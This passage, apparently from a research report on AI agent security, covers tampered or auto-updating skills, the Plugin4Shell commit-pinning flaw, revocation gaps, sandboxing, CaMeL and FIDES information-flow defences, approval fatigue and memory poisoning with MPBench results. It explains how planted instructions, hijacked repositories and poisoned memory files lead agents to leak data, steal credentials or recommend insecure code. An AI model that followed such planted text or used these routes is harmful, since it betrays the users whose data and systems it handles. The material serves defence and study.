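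AIR changed the page after the skill had passed its checks. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that every scanner AIR tried had marked the skill as safe. The replacement content was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address. AIR says the content reached roughly 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. AIR sells security products, so its figure deserves some caution, but the method does not depend on it. Hoppe found the skill file still publicly available in September.

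Scanners could check whether a link in a skill leads to the official site of the product it mentions. This might have exposed AIR's skill, but it wouldn't help when an honest site later changes hands. Treating every outside link as an attack would be useless, because so many skills have them. Li and colleagues report that AIR examined 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 (12.5%) referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. Those skills had been installed 6.7 million times in total. These figures measure exposure, and most of the skills' authors may be honest.

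Some skills download new instructions after installation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one for Moltbook, a website for AI agents, that checks for updates every few hours. Whoever operates the update server can change the behaviour of every agent using the skill without another review, which makes the original review almost meaningless.

Software packages create a similar problem. SafeDep demonstrated this with a script that required a package without specifying a version, so the tool running the script automatically downloaded the latest one. The package could be harmless during review and malicious a month later, without any change to the skill's own files. No scanner could find the malicious code during the review because it would not yet exist.

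### Signing and approval tied to a hash

A digital signature lets software verify that a skill came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. If marketplaces also verified publishers' identities and reserved names for them, attackers would find it harder to imitate popular skills. Li and colleagues judge this feasible without changing the skill format, and note that at least one curated registry already scans and signs skills. However, a signature doesn't show that a skill is safe. AIR could have signed its test skill honestly, and anyone who steals a publisher's signing key can sign malware with it.

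Signing also leaves the publisher free to issue a new version that the user has never approved. To prevent this, the runtime could tie approval to a hash, a short value calculated from a file's content. Any change to the content almost certainly gives a different hash. The procedure would work as follows:

1. When the user approves a skill, the runtime calculates a hash covering all its files and stores the result.
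2. Before loading the skill again, the runtime recalculates the hash.
3. If the two values match, the skill loads. If they differ, the runtime blocks it until the user approves the new version.

This would stop someone from quietly changing an installed skill. But it would also require a new approval for every update, even a spelling correction, and people who see many such requests tend to accept them without reading them. Li and colleagues therefore suggest asking again only when a change passes a threshold.

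That threshold is hard to set well. Counting altered lines would miss small but important changes, since the attacks in SKILL-INJECT often needed only one added sentence, and a single altered web address can send an agent to a different site. Li and colleagues propose judging the change in behaviour instead, but that requires predicting how an agent will act on the new text. A model could make that prediction, but it would have the same weaknesses as the judges that screen skills before installation. It would be simpler to show the user exactly what changed and always ask for approval again when the change affects a script, a link or a requested permission. That would still miss harmful changes written as ordinary prose.

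A hash of the skill's files also does not cover anything the skill fetches. If the skill fetches an outside web page, the agent's behaviour depends on both the page and the files, but the approval records only the hash of the files. In AIR's test, the page changed and the files did not, so a runtime checking the hash would have found a match every time. The review in OpenAI's plugin directory likewise does not cover later changes to a plugin's MCP server.

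For stable material, such as a software manual, the skill's author can include a copy in the skill folder, where the hash will cover it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend self-contained skills for this reason. The runtime could instead store a hash of the outside page and reject any other version. Neither method works for a skill that reports the weather or news, because the content has to change. For such a skill, the runtime could label the page as untrusted input. But the skill can contain an instruction to treat the page as authoritative, as AIR's did, and the model then has to decide whether to accept that instruction from a skill.

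Packages are easier to deal with. An author can pin each one to an exact version and record the versions and hashes of everything it depends on in a lockfile. Li and colleagues argue that requiring pinned dependencies would close the route that SafeDep demonstrated and would not break any legitimate use. Authors would, however, have to update the pins themselves when a package needs a security fix.

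### Plugin4Shell

Pinning a plugin to a reviewed version protects users only if the software checks that it has received that version. Many agents install plugins from Git repositories, where a 40-character hash identifies each saved version, or commit. A marketplace can review one commit and pin the plugin to it, so agents should install the reviewed code whatever the author publishes later.

On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that Git allows a branch, a named line of development, to have a name that looks like a commit hash, and that Git may use the branch when a name could refer to either. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code, and the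 agent would still report a clean installation at the pinned commit. Gemini CLI had a variant of the same mistake.

The attacker had to control the repository. A dishonest author could have that control from the start, and others could gain it by stealing a maintainer's account. AIR reports that hijackers could also exploit the repositories behind existing skills, and in earlier research it counted 925 hijacked skills affecting 134,000 agents. According to Trent, Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the substituted code could reach people who had installed a harmless version and done nothing since.

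A short check fixes this. After fetching the code, the agent looks up which commit is actually in the folder and stops if it isn't the pinned one. AIR argues that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem because the agent does the fetching. A marketplace could restrict plugins to hosts that forbid branch names resembling hashes, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI.

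Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September. The table shows the position on that date.

| Agent | Fixed version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | AIR says Anthropic confirmed the fix on 17 June, but the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists a check on the commits of Git plugins, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
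| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no changelog entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | AIR says Google confirmed on 4 August that it had deprecated the product and would not patch it |

Digital Matters found no vendor advisory and no CVE number, the public identifier that organisations use to track a vulnerability. An administrator who waited for an advisory, or who read only Anthropic's release notes, would have had no reason to treat the update as urgent. GitHub's documentation described a pinned Copilot plugin as protected against changes to its branches, but AIR found that protection missing.

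AIR's claim that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable is an estimate of how many were exposed, not how many were attacked. AIR has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells a marketplace that it says was unaffected. But OpenAI's changelog independently supports the central finding, and the missing check is easy to understand. The flaw was a programming mistake with a testable fix, like the errors in how Claude Code handled repository settings. Pinning is still worthwhile in the repaired agents, but a verified pin would accept AIR's test skill from June because its files never changed.

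### Revocation

Signatures and hashes don't remove a malicious skill that somebody has already approved. Li and colleagues report Zenity's findings that, in the July campaign on skills.sh, the hosting platforms took down the listings and repositories within twelve hours of being notified. Copies survived in other repositories, on sites that had mirrored the listing and on users' computers. The attackers had also put the same installation file in seven locations, so removing one left the others available.

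Faster removal would have protected some new users but not existing ones. An agent normally loads its local copy of a skill without checking with the marketplace that the skill is still safe. Li and colleagues point out that the specification provides no way to send a revocation to those copies.

A runtime could check each skill against a public list of withdrawn skills before loading it. A list of file hashes would block exact copies from any source, but an attacker could avoid it by changing a single character. A list of revoked publisher keys would also cover altered copies signed with the same key, if the runtime refused unsigned skills. Someone would need to run the list and handle mistaken entries, and runtimes would need a rule for what to do when they can't reach it.

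Successfully revoking a skill does not undo what it has already done. Users have to replace any credentials it may have stolen. They also have to inspect their standing instruction files, because a skill with permission to write files can leave instructions there that remain after the skill is removed.

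## Limits enforced outside the model

Training, screening and revocation all leave some chance that an agent will follow a planted instruction, so developers can also limit what a deceived agent can do.

A limit is enforced outside the model if it would hold even if an attacker dictated every word the model produced. Claude Code's deny rules meet this test, but a second model that reviews each action does not, because an attacker may deceive it too. Enforced limits still depend on correct code and well-chosen rules, since a limit that works as written can fail to cover the attack.

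### Least privilege and isolation

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. An agent that answers questions about a calendar needs to read the calendar, but it doesn't need to change it or use email. If the runtime provides no way to send email, a planted instruction can't make the agent send any.

Least privilege does little to stop an agent from misusing the access its job requires. An agent that has to send email can send a confidential file to a stranger, the wrong file to the right person, or a false statement to a customer. Restricting who it can email prevents only the first.

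File isolation restricts which folders a program can read or change. It would have confined the GIF skill's ransomware to the folders open to the agent, though the ransomware could still have encrypted those. Network isolation restricts which servers a program can contact. It doesn't cover links that the user opens, and the PowerPoint demonstration used such a link to get around it on Claude's web interface. An approved server can also receive data it shouldn't. In tests by Gao and colleagues, a fixed list of approved destinations let through 75.0% of the attacks that agents attempted, including some that used the task's own recipient.

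Permission rules apply only to the tool call the model requests. If the model runs a script that sends data, the rule checks the command that started the script, not the transmission. A sandbox restricts the running program, so it also covers the script. Li and colleagues note that Claude Code now offers file and network isolation, which it lacked when Anthropic introduced skills.

### Six restricted designs

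These controls limit an agent's access regardless of why it is acting. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that take the reason into account. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What remains open |
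|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't do anything that isn't on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before the agent reads untrusted text | An injection can change what goes into a call, such as an email's body |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can cause a wrong answer about itself |
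| Dual LLM | One model plans without reading untrusted text, and another reads it without tools | An injection can change the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models | An injection can still change an email's body |
| Context minimisation | The runtime removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into an action, such as a database query | It addresses only some injections, in the user's own prompt |

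This protection makes agents less flexible. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can give reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They applied the patterns to ten kinds of application, and only the dual-LLM pattern suited the software-engineering agent, which is the closest of the ten to Claude Code and Codex.

### CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute system. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and proposes an extension.

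Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's report and email the summary to Dana, their manager. The agent has a summarising skill that the user wrote. Someone has planted an instruction in the report to email the company's customer list to an outside address. CaMeL would handle the task as follows:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and the skill, but not the report. It writes a short program that reads the report, has it summarised and emails the summary to Dana.
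2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs this plan. It fetches the report and attaches a provenance label and a list of the people who may read it.
3. The interpreter passes the report to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The planted instruction may deceive this model, but the model can only return a different summary.
4. The interpreter stores the summary and keeps track of its origin in the report.
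5. Before the email goes out, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its arguments and their labels. Dana's address came from the user, and Dana may read the report, so the policy allows the call.

The customer list stays where it is, because no step in the plan reads or sends it. A plan can contain branches, such as one for an urgent report and one for a routine report. Untrusted text can influence which branch runs, but it can't add a new one.

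Fixing the plan doesn't protect the data the plan uses. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends Bob a message. An attacker could redirect the message by posting a false address in the channel, without changing any step of the plan. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would block this, but it would also block the real address, because that comes from the same channel.

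### FIDES labels what the agent has read

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model choose its next step as it goes. Every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both kinds is untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two documents, only people who may read both may read the result:

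readers(combined) = readers(first) ∩ readers(second)

If Ana, Dana and Lee may read one document and Dana, Lee and Max may read another, only Dana and Lee may read a summary of both.

The runtime can then enforce two conditions. The first is that no untrusted text influenced the decision to act. The second is that every recipient is permitted to read the data the agent is about to send. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires the first condition for actions with consequences, such as making a payment, and either condition for tools that send data out.

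In the example, the session starts as trusted. When the agent fetches the supplier's report, FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model has a quarantined model summarise the text, and FIDES stores the summary in a second variable. The planning model then requests an email to Dana with the second variable as the body. The runtime allows the email because the planning model has read nothing untrusted.

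The planning model can also open the report itself. The planted instruction then enters the model's context, and everything the model decides afterwards counts as untrusted. If it tries to email the customer list to the outside address, the call fails both conditions and the runtime blocks it. The model can still email the summary to Dana, as long as she is allowed to read everything that went into it.

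Some tasks depend on what a document contains, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if the report proposes one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, so the report influences the plan by only one bit. A policy may allow that much influence, though an attacker can still choose the answer.

Neither design guarantees a truthful summary. Costa and colleagues point out that a planted instruction could make the quarantined model return an empty one. A stricter policy could require the email's body to contain only trusted text, but the agent could then never email a summary of an untrusted report. FIDES also doesn't stop an observer from learning a limited amount from the order of the agent's tool calls.

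### What the guarantees cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. An ordinary agent carried out 152 planted instructions. With policy checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks against any design, after excluding a few cases that AgentDojo scored as successes, including attempts the runtime blocked and attacks that only changed some text. An organisation that depends on accurate summaries might count the altered text as a successful attack.

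The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Much of the variation comes from how often the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do. By the researchers' count, it has to do so in 5% of the office tasks but more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. In many banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks the resulting payments by design, because an attacker might have written the file.

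GPT-4o is an old model, and better models lose less task completion under these defences. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

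The loss of usefulness also varies by task. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), a web-page summarising agent with isolation like CaMeL's resisted all 210 attacks and adequately summarised nine of ten clean pages. Summarising suits this design because the plan is the same whatever the page contains. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a much worse result on newly generated test cases. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, a model-based filter, the attack success rate was 7.5% and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may represent a single successful attack.

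Nasr and colleagues broke most of the filters they tested by adapting their attacks, so results on fixed attacks like these can make a filter look like a better trade-off than it is. CaMeL is less exposed to this kind of adaptation because rewording an injection can't add a step to its plan. Existing benchmarks can't measure this advantage well on the strongest models. In a second test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, and Fable 5 failed on only 1.5%.

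Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison overstates how much protection reduces the number of tasks an agent finishes, because it allows the protected agent no human approvals while the ordinary agent acts as if someone had approved everything. They repeated the AgentDojo test with o3-mini and counted only the tasks that each agent could finish without approval. The ordinary agent, which had to ask before every consequential action, finished 24.3%. FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, their extension of FIDES that tells the planning model about the policies, finished 59.1%.

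CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of the applicants to Julie on Slack. The coordinating agent put the database text into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step to its plan to email an outside address. Each agent ran CaMeL, though without data policies. The researchers prevented this by making agents pass instructions and data separately and keep the labels attached.

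### When a stranger's skill supplies part of the plan

The summarising skill in the example was the user's own. Schmotz and colleagues object that designs like CaMeL and FIDES assume that trusted sources, such as the user's request, determine the plan. A downloaded skill breaks this assumption because it gives the agent new instructions during the task.

Suppose the user had downloaded the summarising skill, and it contained a step to upload every report to an archive server. If the planning model reads the skill as trusted text, the upload becomes part of the plan and CaMeL executes it. The objection is correct about the plan but weaker against data policies, which could still block the upload because the server isn't among the report's permitted readers. But under the rule that Kolluri and colleagues use, a trusted decision is enough to send data, so the upload would go through. A stricter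 policy would require both a trusted decision and a permitted reader.

Costa and colleagues assume that system messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks hidden in them. A runtime that applied these assumptions literally would also trust the description of every installed skill, because those descriptions are part of the system prompt.

Prudentia lets users endorse untrusted text, which changes its label to trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks, where one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Endorsing a downloaded skill would likewise give it the user's authority and let the agent follow it. But the endorsement would cover every line in the file, including any that an attacker had planted, so it would reproduce the consent gap.

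Other proposals confine a skill to the capabilities it declares. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a sandbox in which a skill can't access any resource outside its declared set. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) requires a manifest of permissions for each skill and checks the agent's actions against it. On SKILL-INJECT, across three coding agents, SkillGuard reduced the attack success rate from 35.3% to 20.7% for context-dependent injections and from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious ones. It used 24.7% more tokens.

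About one attack in five therefore still worked. A malicious step often needs the same permission as a legitimate one, and an attacker who writes the skill can also write its manifest. In tests by Gao and colleagues, SkillGuard checked the type of permission for outgoing data but not the destination. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some high-risk permissions need finer limits, such as lists of what to allow. SkillGuard also uses a model to work out which permissions a shell command needs, so that part of the check isn't strictly enforced.

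A runtime could keep the skill in a separate context, as the guardian designed by Fujinuma and colleagues does, and give the working agent only a cleaned version. But the agent still follows whatever text the guardian returns, so an injected instruction that survives the cleaning has as much authority as it had in the original skill. CaMeL avoids this problem with documents by hiding them from the planning model, but that wouldn't work for a skill, because the planning model has to read the skill's instructions to follow them.

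CaMeLoT offers a further check that doesn't depend on who contributed a step. It converts CaMeL's plan into a formal model of every path the plan could take and tests it against an organisation's rules before any tool runs. One such rule is that the recipient and amount of a payment must never come from untrusted data:

always(send_money → not (recipient_untrusted or amount_untrusted))

If a plan breaks a rule, the planning model receives the offending path and tries again. This could catch a bad step that a skill introduced, but only if someone has written a rule against it. CaMeLoT also treats the prompt as trusted, so if a skill placed there supplied the recipient's address, the address would be trusted too.

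### Confirmation prompts depend on attention

When no rule can determine whether an action is legitimate, the runtime can pause and prompt the user for approval. The runtime enforces the pause, but the protection depends on the user noticing the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent systems, making them one of the most common controls.

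Security researchers have long documented the limits of asking people to approve actions they can't fully evaluate, according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). Agents make this harder because the action itself may not contain the information a user needs. For example, an approval prompt for running a setup script doesn't show what the script will do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information. People tend to report failures, so these numbers don't show how often approval works.

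Users also pay less attention as the prompts accumulate, which researchers call approval fatigue. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust, and using it to grant wider permissions could be a mistake. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity have identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to induce it deliberately.

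Asking a person to approve more actions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer whose attention declines with each request. In that model, the safest policy refers only some of the risky actions to a person. The study didn't test real reviewers, so it supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how many requests are too many.

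Information-flow control can reduce the number of approval requests, because the runtime needs to ask only about actions it can't show to be safe. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed across all the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent needed 48.2 on average, the same agent with labels and policy checks needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 and FIDES needed 36.8, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The researchers assumed that a person would correctly reject any malicious action, so they didn't measure how well people make these decisions.

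*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents erodes the abilities people need to do it well, so their decisions get worse with practice. The argument draws on an older finding that operators of automated systems who rarely do a task themselves lose the skill and awareness they need to step in. An agent's user also has to follow long plans and judge technical steps while trying to get their own work done. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act.

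Their position paper reports no experiment, but several of its proposals are practical. An agent could finish a logical unit of work before presenting its changes, so that the user can review related actions together. Employers could separate the person who approves an action from the person who benefits from it. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval prompts display the labels on the data involved, since an attacker can't alter these labels by rewording an injection. They leave the design of such prompts to future work.

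## How untrusted content becomes trusted memory

A runtime gate can stop an agent from following a planted instruction to send a file. But if the agent has copied the instruction into its notes, a later session may load those notes as trusted memory. Attackers exploit this by planting false or malicious notes, which is called memory poisoning.

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to summarise a blog post about office suppliers. Text in the post leads the agent to save a note that the manager prefers a particular firm. Three weeks later, the manager asks for a shortlist of suppliers, and the agent puts that firm first.

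Without memory, an injection works only while the planted text is in the context window, so the attacker has to get it there again for each session. With memory, one successful write can be enough. When the agent draws up the shortlist, the blog post is no longer in the context and may no longer exist, so scanning that day's inputs would not reveal the source. The note also looks more trustworthy to the model than the post did, because it is a short statement about the user's preferences, listed with others that really did come from the user.

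*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares this to cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a website run an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. In a "reflected" attack, the code arrives with a single request, while in a "stored" attack, the site saves the code, perhaps in a comment, and serves it to everyone who opens the page.

Memory poisoning can fail in more ways than an ordinary injection because the agent has to store the content, a later session has to retrieve it, and the model then has to act on it. For example, a planted note about suppliers does nothing if the user never asks about suppliers. A high success rate for storing content therefore doesn't mean that the whole attack usually succeeds.

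### Four ways an agent writes to memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and what determines its content.

| Channel | What triggers the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The instruction itself |
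| Standing save policy | Any content the agent meets during a task | The model's judgement of whether the content fits the policy |
| Consolidation | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model that follows it |
| Experience to procedure | A new kind of task, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user or a success | The model's judgement that the work is worth reusing |

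The explicit channel lets a user tell an agent to remember a fact, such as an allergy. An attacker can exploit it by putting a similar instruction in an email, because the model may treat that instruction as if the user had written it.

A standing save policy is a line in the system prompt that tells the agent to save relevant or important information. An attacker can exploit it with a false statement, without writing an instruction. For example, a document can claim that employees normally log in to the company network through a certain website, and the agent may save this because it looks useful. Dash and colleagues blame vague policies, since "relevant" doesn't specify whose claims the agent may store.

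In consolidation, a model condenses the conversation into a shorter record. It receives the user's messages, web pages and tool results together, and consolidation prompts typically don't tell it to treat these sources differently. The model may judge a claim important enough to keep because it appears several times. Outside documents also take up space in the context window, so whoever writes them has some influence over when consolidation happens.

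The last channel turns completed work into a skill. If a stranger's document added a step to the work, such as fetching a settings file from an outside server, the agent can save that step as part of the skill. Dash and colleagues consider this more serious than a false fact because a skill directs what the agent does. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, also revises its skills after using them. It treats each run that finishes without an error as evidence that the steps are right, so revision can entrench a bad step. Such a skill never goes through a marketplace, a scanner or an installation prompt, and the user may not know that it exists.

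The channel of a memory write depends on what triggered it, not on the kind of content. If a user asks the agent to save its work as a skill, the write belongs to the explicit channel. In every channel, agents typically store what the model has decided to save without checking it further.

### Poisoned instruction files

An attacker can also change an agent's memory without the model saving a memory itself. A skill that can write files can add a line to CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and the line stays there after the user removes the skill. Li and colleagues point out that the line changes the agent's behaviour even in sessions where the skill never activates, and that the agent can't distinguish it from a line the user wrote. A hash of the skill's own files would not reveal the edit. Gadgil and colleagues note that some malicious skills on ClawHub poisoned agents' memory files this way.

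Researchers at Cisco demonstrated a related attack on Claude Code, which keeps notes for each project in files called MEMORY.md. The user asked Claude to set up a repository and agreed to install its software packages. A script that ran during installation overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer. Switching off automatic memory would not have helped, because the script also changed the user's settings to turn it back on.

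The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into the system prompt. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to store an API key, it recommended a source file shared with the rest of the team and gave no security warning. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. This change reduces the memories' authority over the model but doesn't prevent a script from editing them.

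Anthropic told Cisco that it regards the computer's user as fully trusted, that scripts running as the user may change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. This position is reasonable for the initial break-in, since a script with the user's full access could simply steal the key. But a poisoned memory can do harm that a one-off theft can't, because the agent may keep recommending insecure code for months and colleagues may copy it.

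Gadgil and colleagues studied what happens once an attacker's text is in such a file. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and tested Claude Code and Codex with four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The planted text was meant to make the agents steal credentials, use tools without permission or promote a brand. It influenced both current and later sessions, though the success rate varied widely with the model, the goal and the sequence of sessions.

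However, the agents rarely overwrote their own instruction files because of outside content they had read. The researchers suggest that agents treat these files as privileged. The researchers tried such attacks only in an initial exploration, so the result is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do. Attackers also have an easier route, because people share CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files publicly, and anyone who copies one adopts every instruction in it.

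### MPBench

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench to measure both the write and its later effect. It has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless examples, covering seven kinds of work such as email, web browsing and running scripts. The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with default settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Each case went as follows:

1. The agent received an ordinary task involving a document, email or other outside content with an attack in it.
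2. After the session, a judge model checked whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's content or a paraphrase of it.
3. If it did, the agent received a related request in a new session, and a judge checked whether the stored content had influenced the response.

In the table, "stored" is the percentage of cases in which the attacker's content reached memory. "Used" is the percentage of those cases in which the stored content affected the later session. "Both" is the product of the two, which is the success rate for the whole attack.

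| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | Used | Both | Hermes: stored | Used | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3 | 44.2 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 86.3 | 36.8 |
| Command that waits for the user's reply | 67.9 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 76.0 | 92.8 | 70.5 |
| Claim repeated so that consolidation keeps it | 45.1 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 59.5 |
| False fact that fits the save policy | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 64.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
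| False record of a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 | 26.0 |
| Bad step in a saved procedure | – | – | – | 58.3 | 61.7 | 36.0 |
| Average | 34.2 | 17.4 | – | 66.7 | 64.7 | – |

OpenClaw has no entry for saved procedures because it doesn't turn its work into skills automatically.

When given a direct command to remember content, the agent on OpenClaw stored it in 18.25% of cases and later used it in 44.23% of those, so the whole attack worked about 8.1% of the time (0.1825 × 0.4423). Commands that waited for the user's reply got content into memory almost four times as often, but the agent later used a much smaller share of it, so the overall rate was nearly the same. Measuring only writes to memory would make the waiting commands look far more dangerous than the direct ones.

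The benchmark gives each stored entry only one chance to take effect, whereas a real entry might remain for months. If an entry has a 13.8% chance of influencing each related request, independently of the others, it has a 1 − 0.862¹⁰, or about 77%, chance of influencing at least one of ten. Real requests are not independent, since an entry that has no effect on one request may well have no effect on the next. Even so, a low rate for one request can understate the risk from an entry that nobody deletes.

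OpenClaw's low rates also depend on the attacks and the model. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tuned attack succeeded from start to finish in 87.5% of 56 cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4.

MPBench also simplifies some of the routes. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers put the outside content next to the user's request, labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it. They acknowledge this limitation and their reliance on one model. *MemPoison* (2026) helps address the reliance on one model by running 1,227 hand-validated cases on models from several families and on three memory designs. Poisoning remained effective across all of them.

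### Automatic loading

Both agents in MPBench ran the same model, so the differences between them come from their runtimes. Hermes saves more freely and consolidates memory at 2,200 characters, a threshold a long document can easily reach.

The agents also differ in how stored text gets back into the context. At the start of every session, Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt, the part of the context that models are trained to give the most authority. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool, so an entry has no effect unless the model decides to search and the search returns that entry.

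Dash and colleagues attribute Hermes's high rate of use to this automatic loading. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of loading, because the two agents also have different system prompts and store different entries. A cleaner test would run one agent with automatic loading on and off.

Dash and colleagues conclude that letting agents write and retrieve memories freely helps them with long tasks and also makes them easier to poison. But an agent that has to search for its memories may not look up a user's allergy before booking a restaurant.

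### Why injection detectors miss plausible facts

Dash and colleagues also tested four defences designed for prompt injection. They divided the attacks into explicit ones, which contain recognisable signs such as a command to remember something, and subtle ones, which read like ordinary content. The subtle attacks include false facts, false records of past successes and bad steps in procedures. The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the defences for memory poisoning.

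| Defence | Explicit attacks caught | Subtle attacks caught | Harmless content flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |

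PromptArmor did best overall, catching 84% of explicit attacks but only 43% of subtle ones. No detector caught half of the subtle attacks, with or without retraining. PromptArmor uses a model with 70 billion parameters, while PIGuard's has 86 million, so a larger model seems to help. Retraining helped PIGuard catch more subtle attacks, but it then caught slightly fewer explicit ones and flagged more harmless content.

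An injection detector looks for commands to the model, so it can miss a false statement about a company's login page, which contains no command. To recognise the attack, the detector would need information about which websites the company uses, and training on more poisoned documents can't supply that. SKILL-INJECT's backup instruction posed the same difficulty.

These results may also overstate how well the detectors work, since nobody had tuned the attacks to evade them. Dash and colleagues argue that defences should check content against what the agent is authorised to remember, just before the agent stores it. Memory-specific filters take this approach.

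### From AgentPoison to sleeper memory poisoning

AgentPoison, an early attack from 2024, showed that malicious entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base could redirect its later behaviour, but the attacker needed direct access to the store. MINJA, from 2025, planted malicious records using only ordinary queries to the agent, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026).

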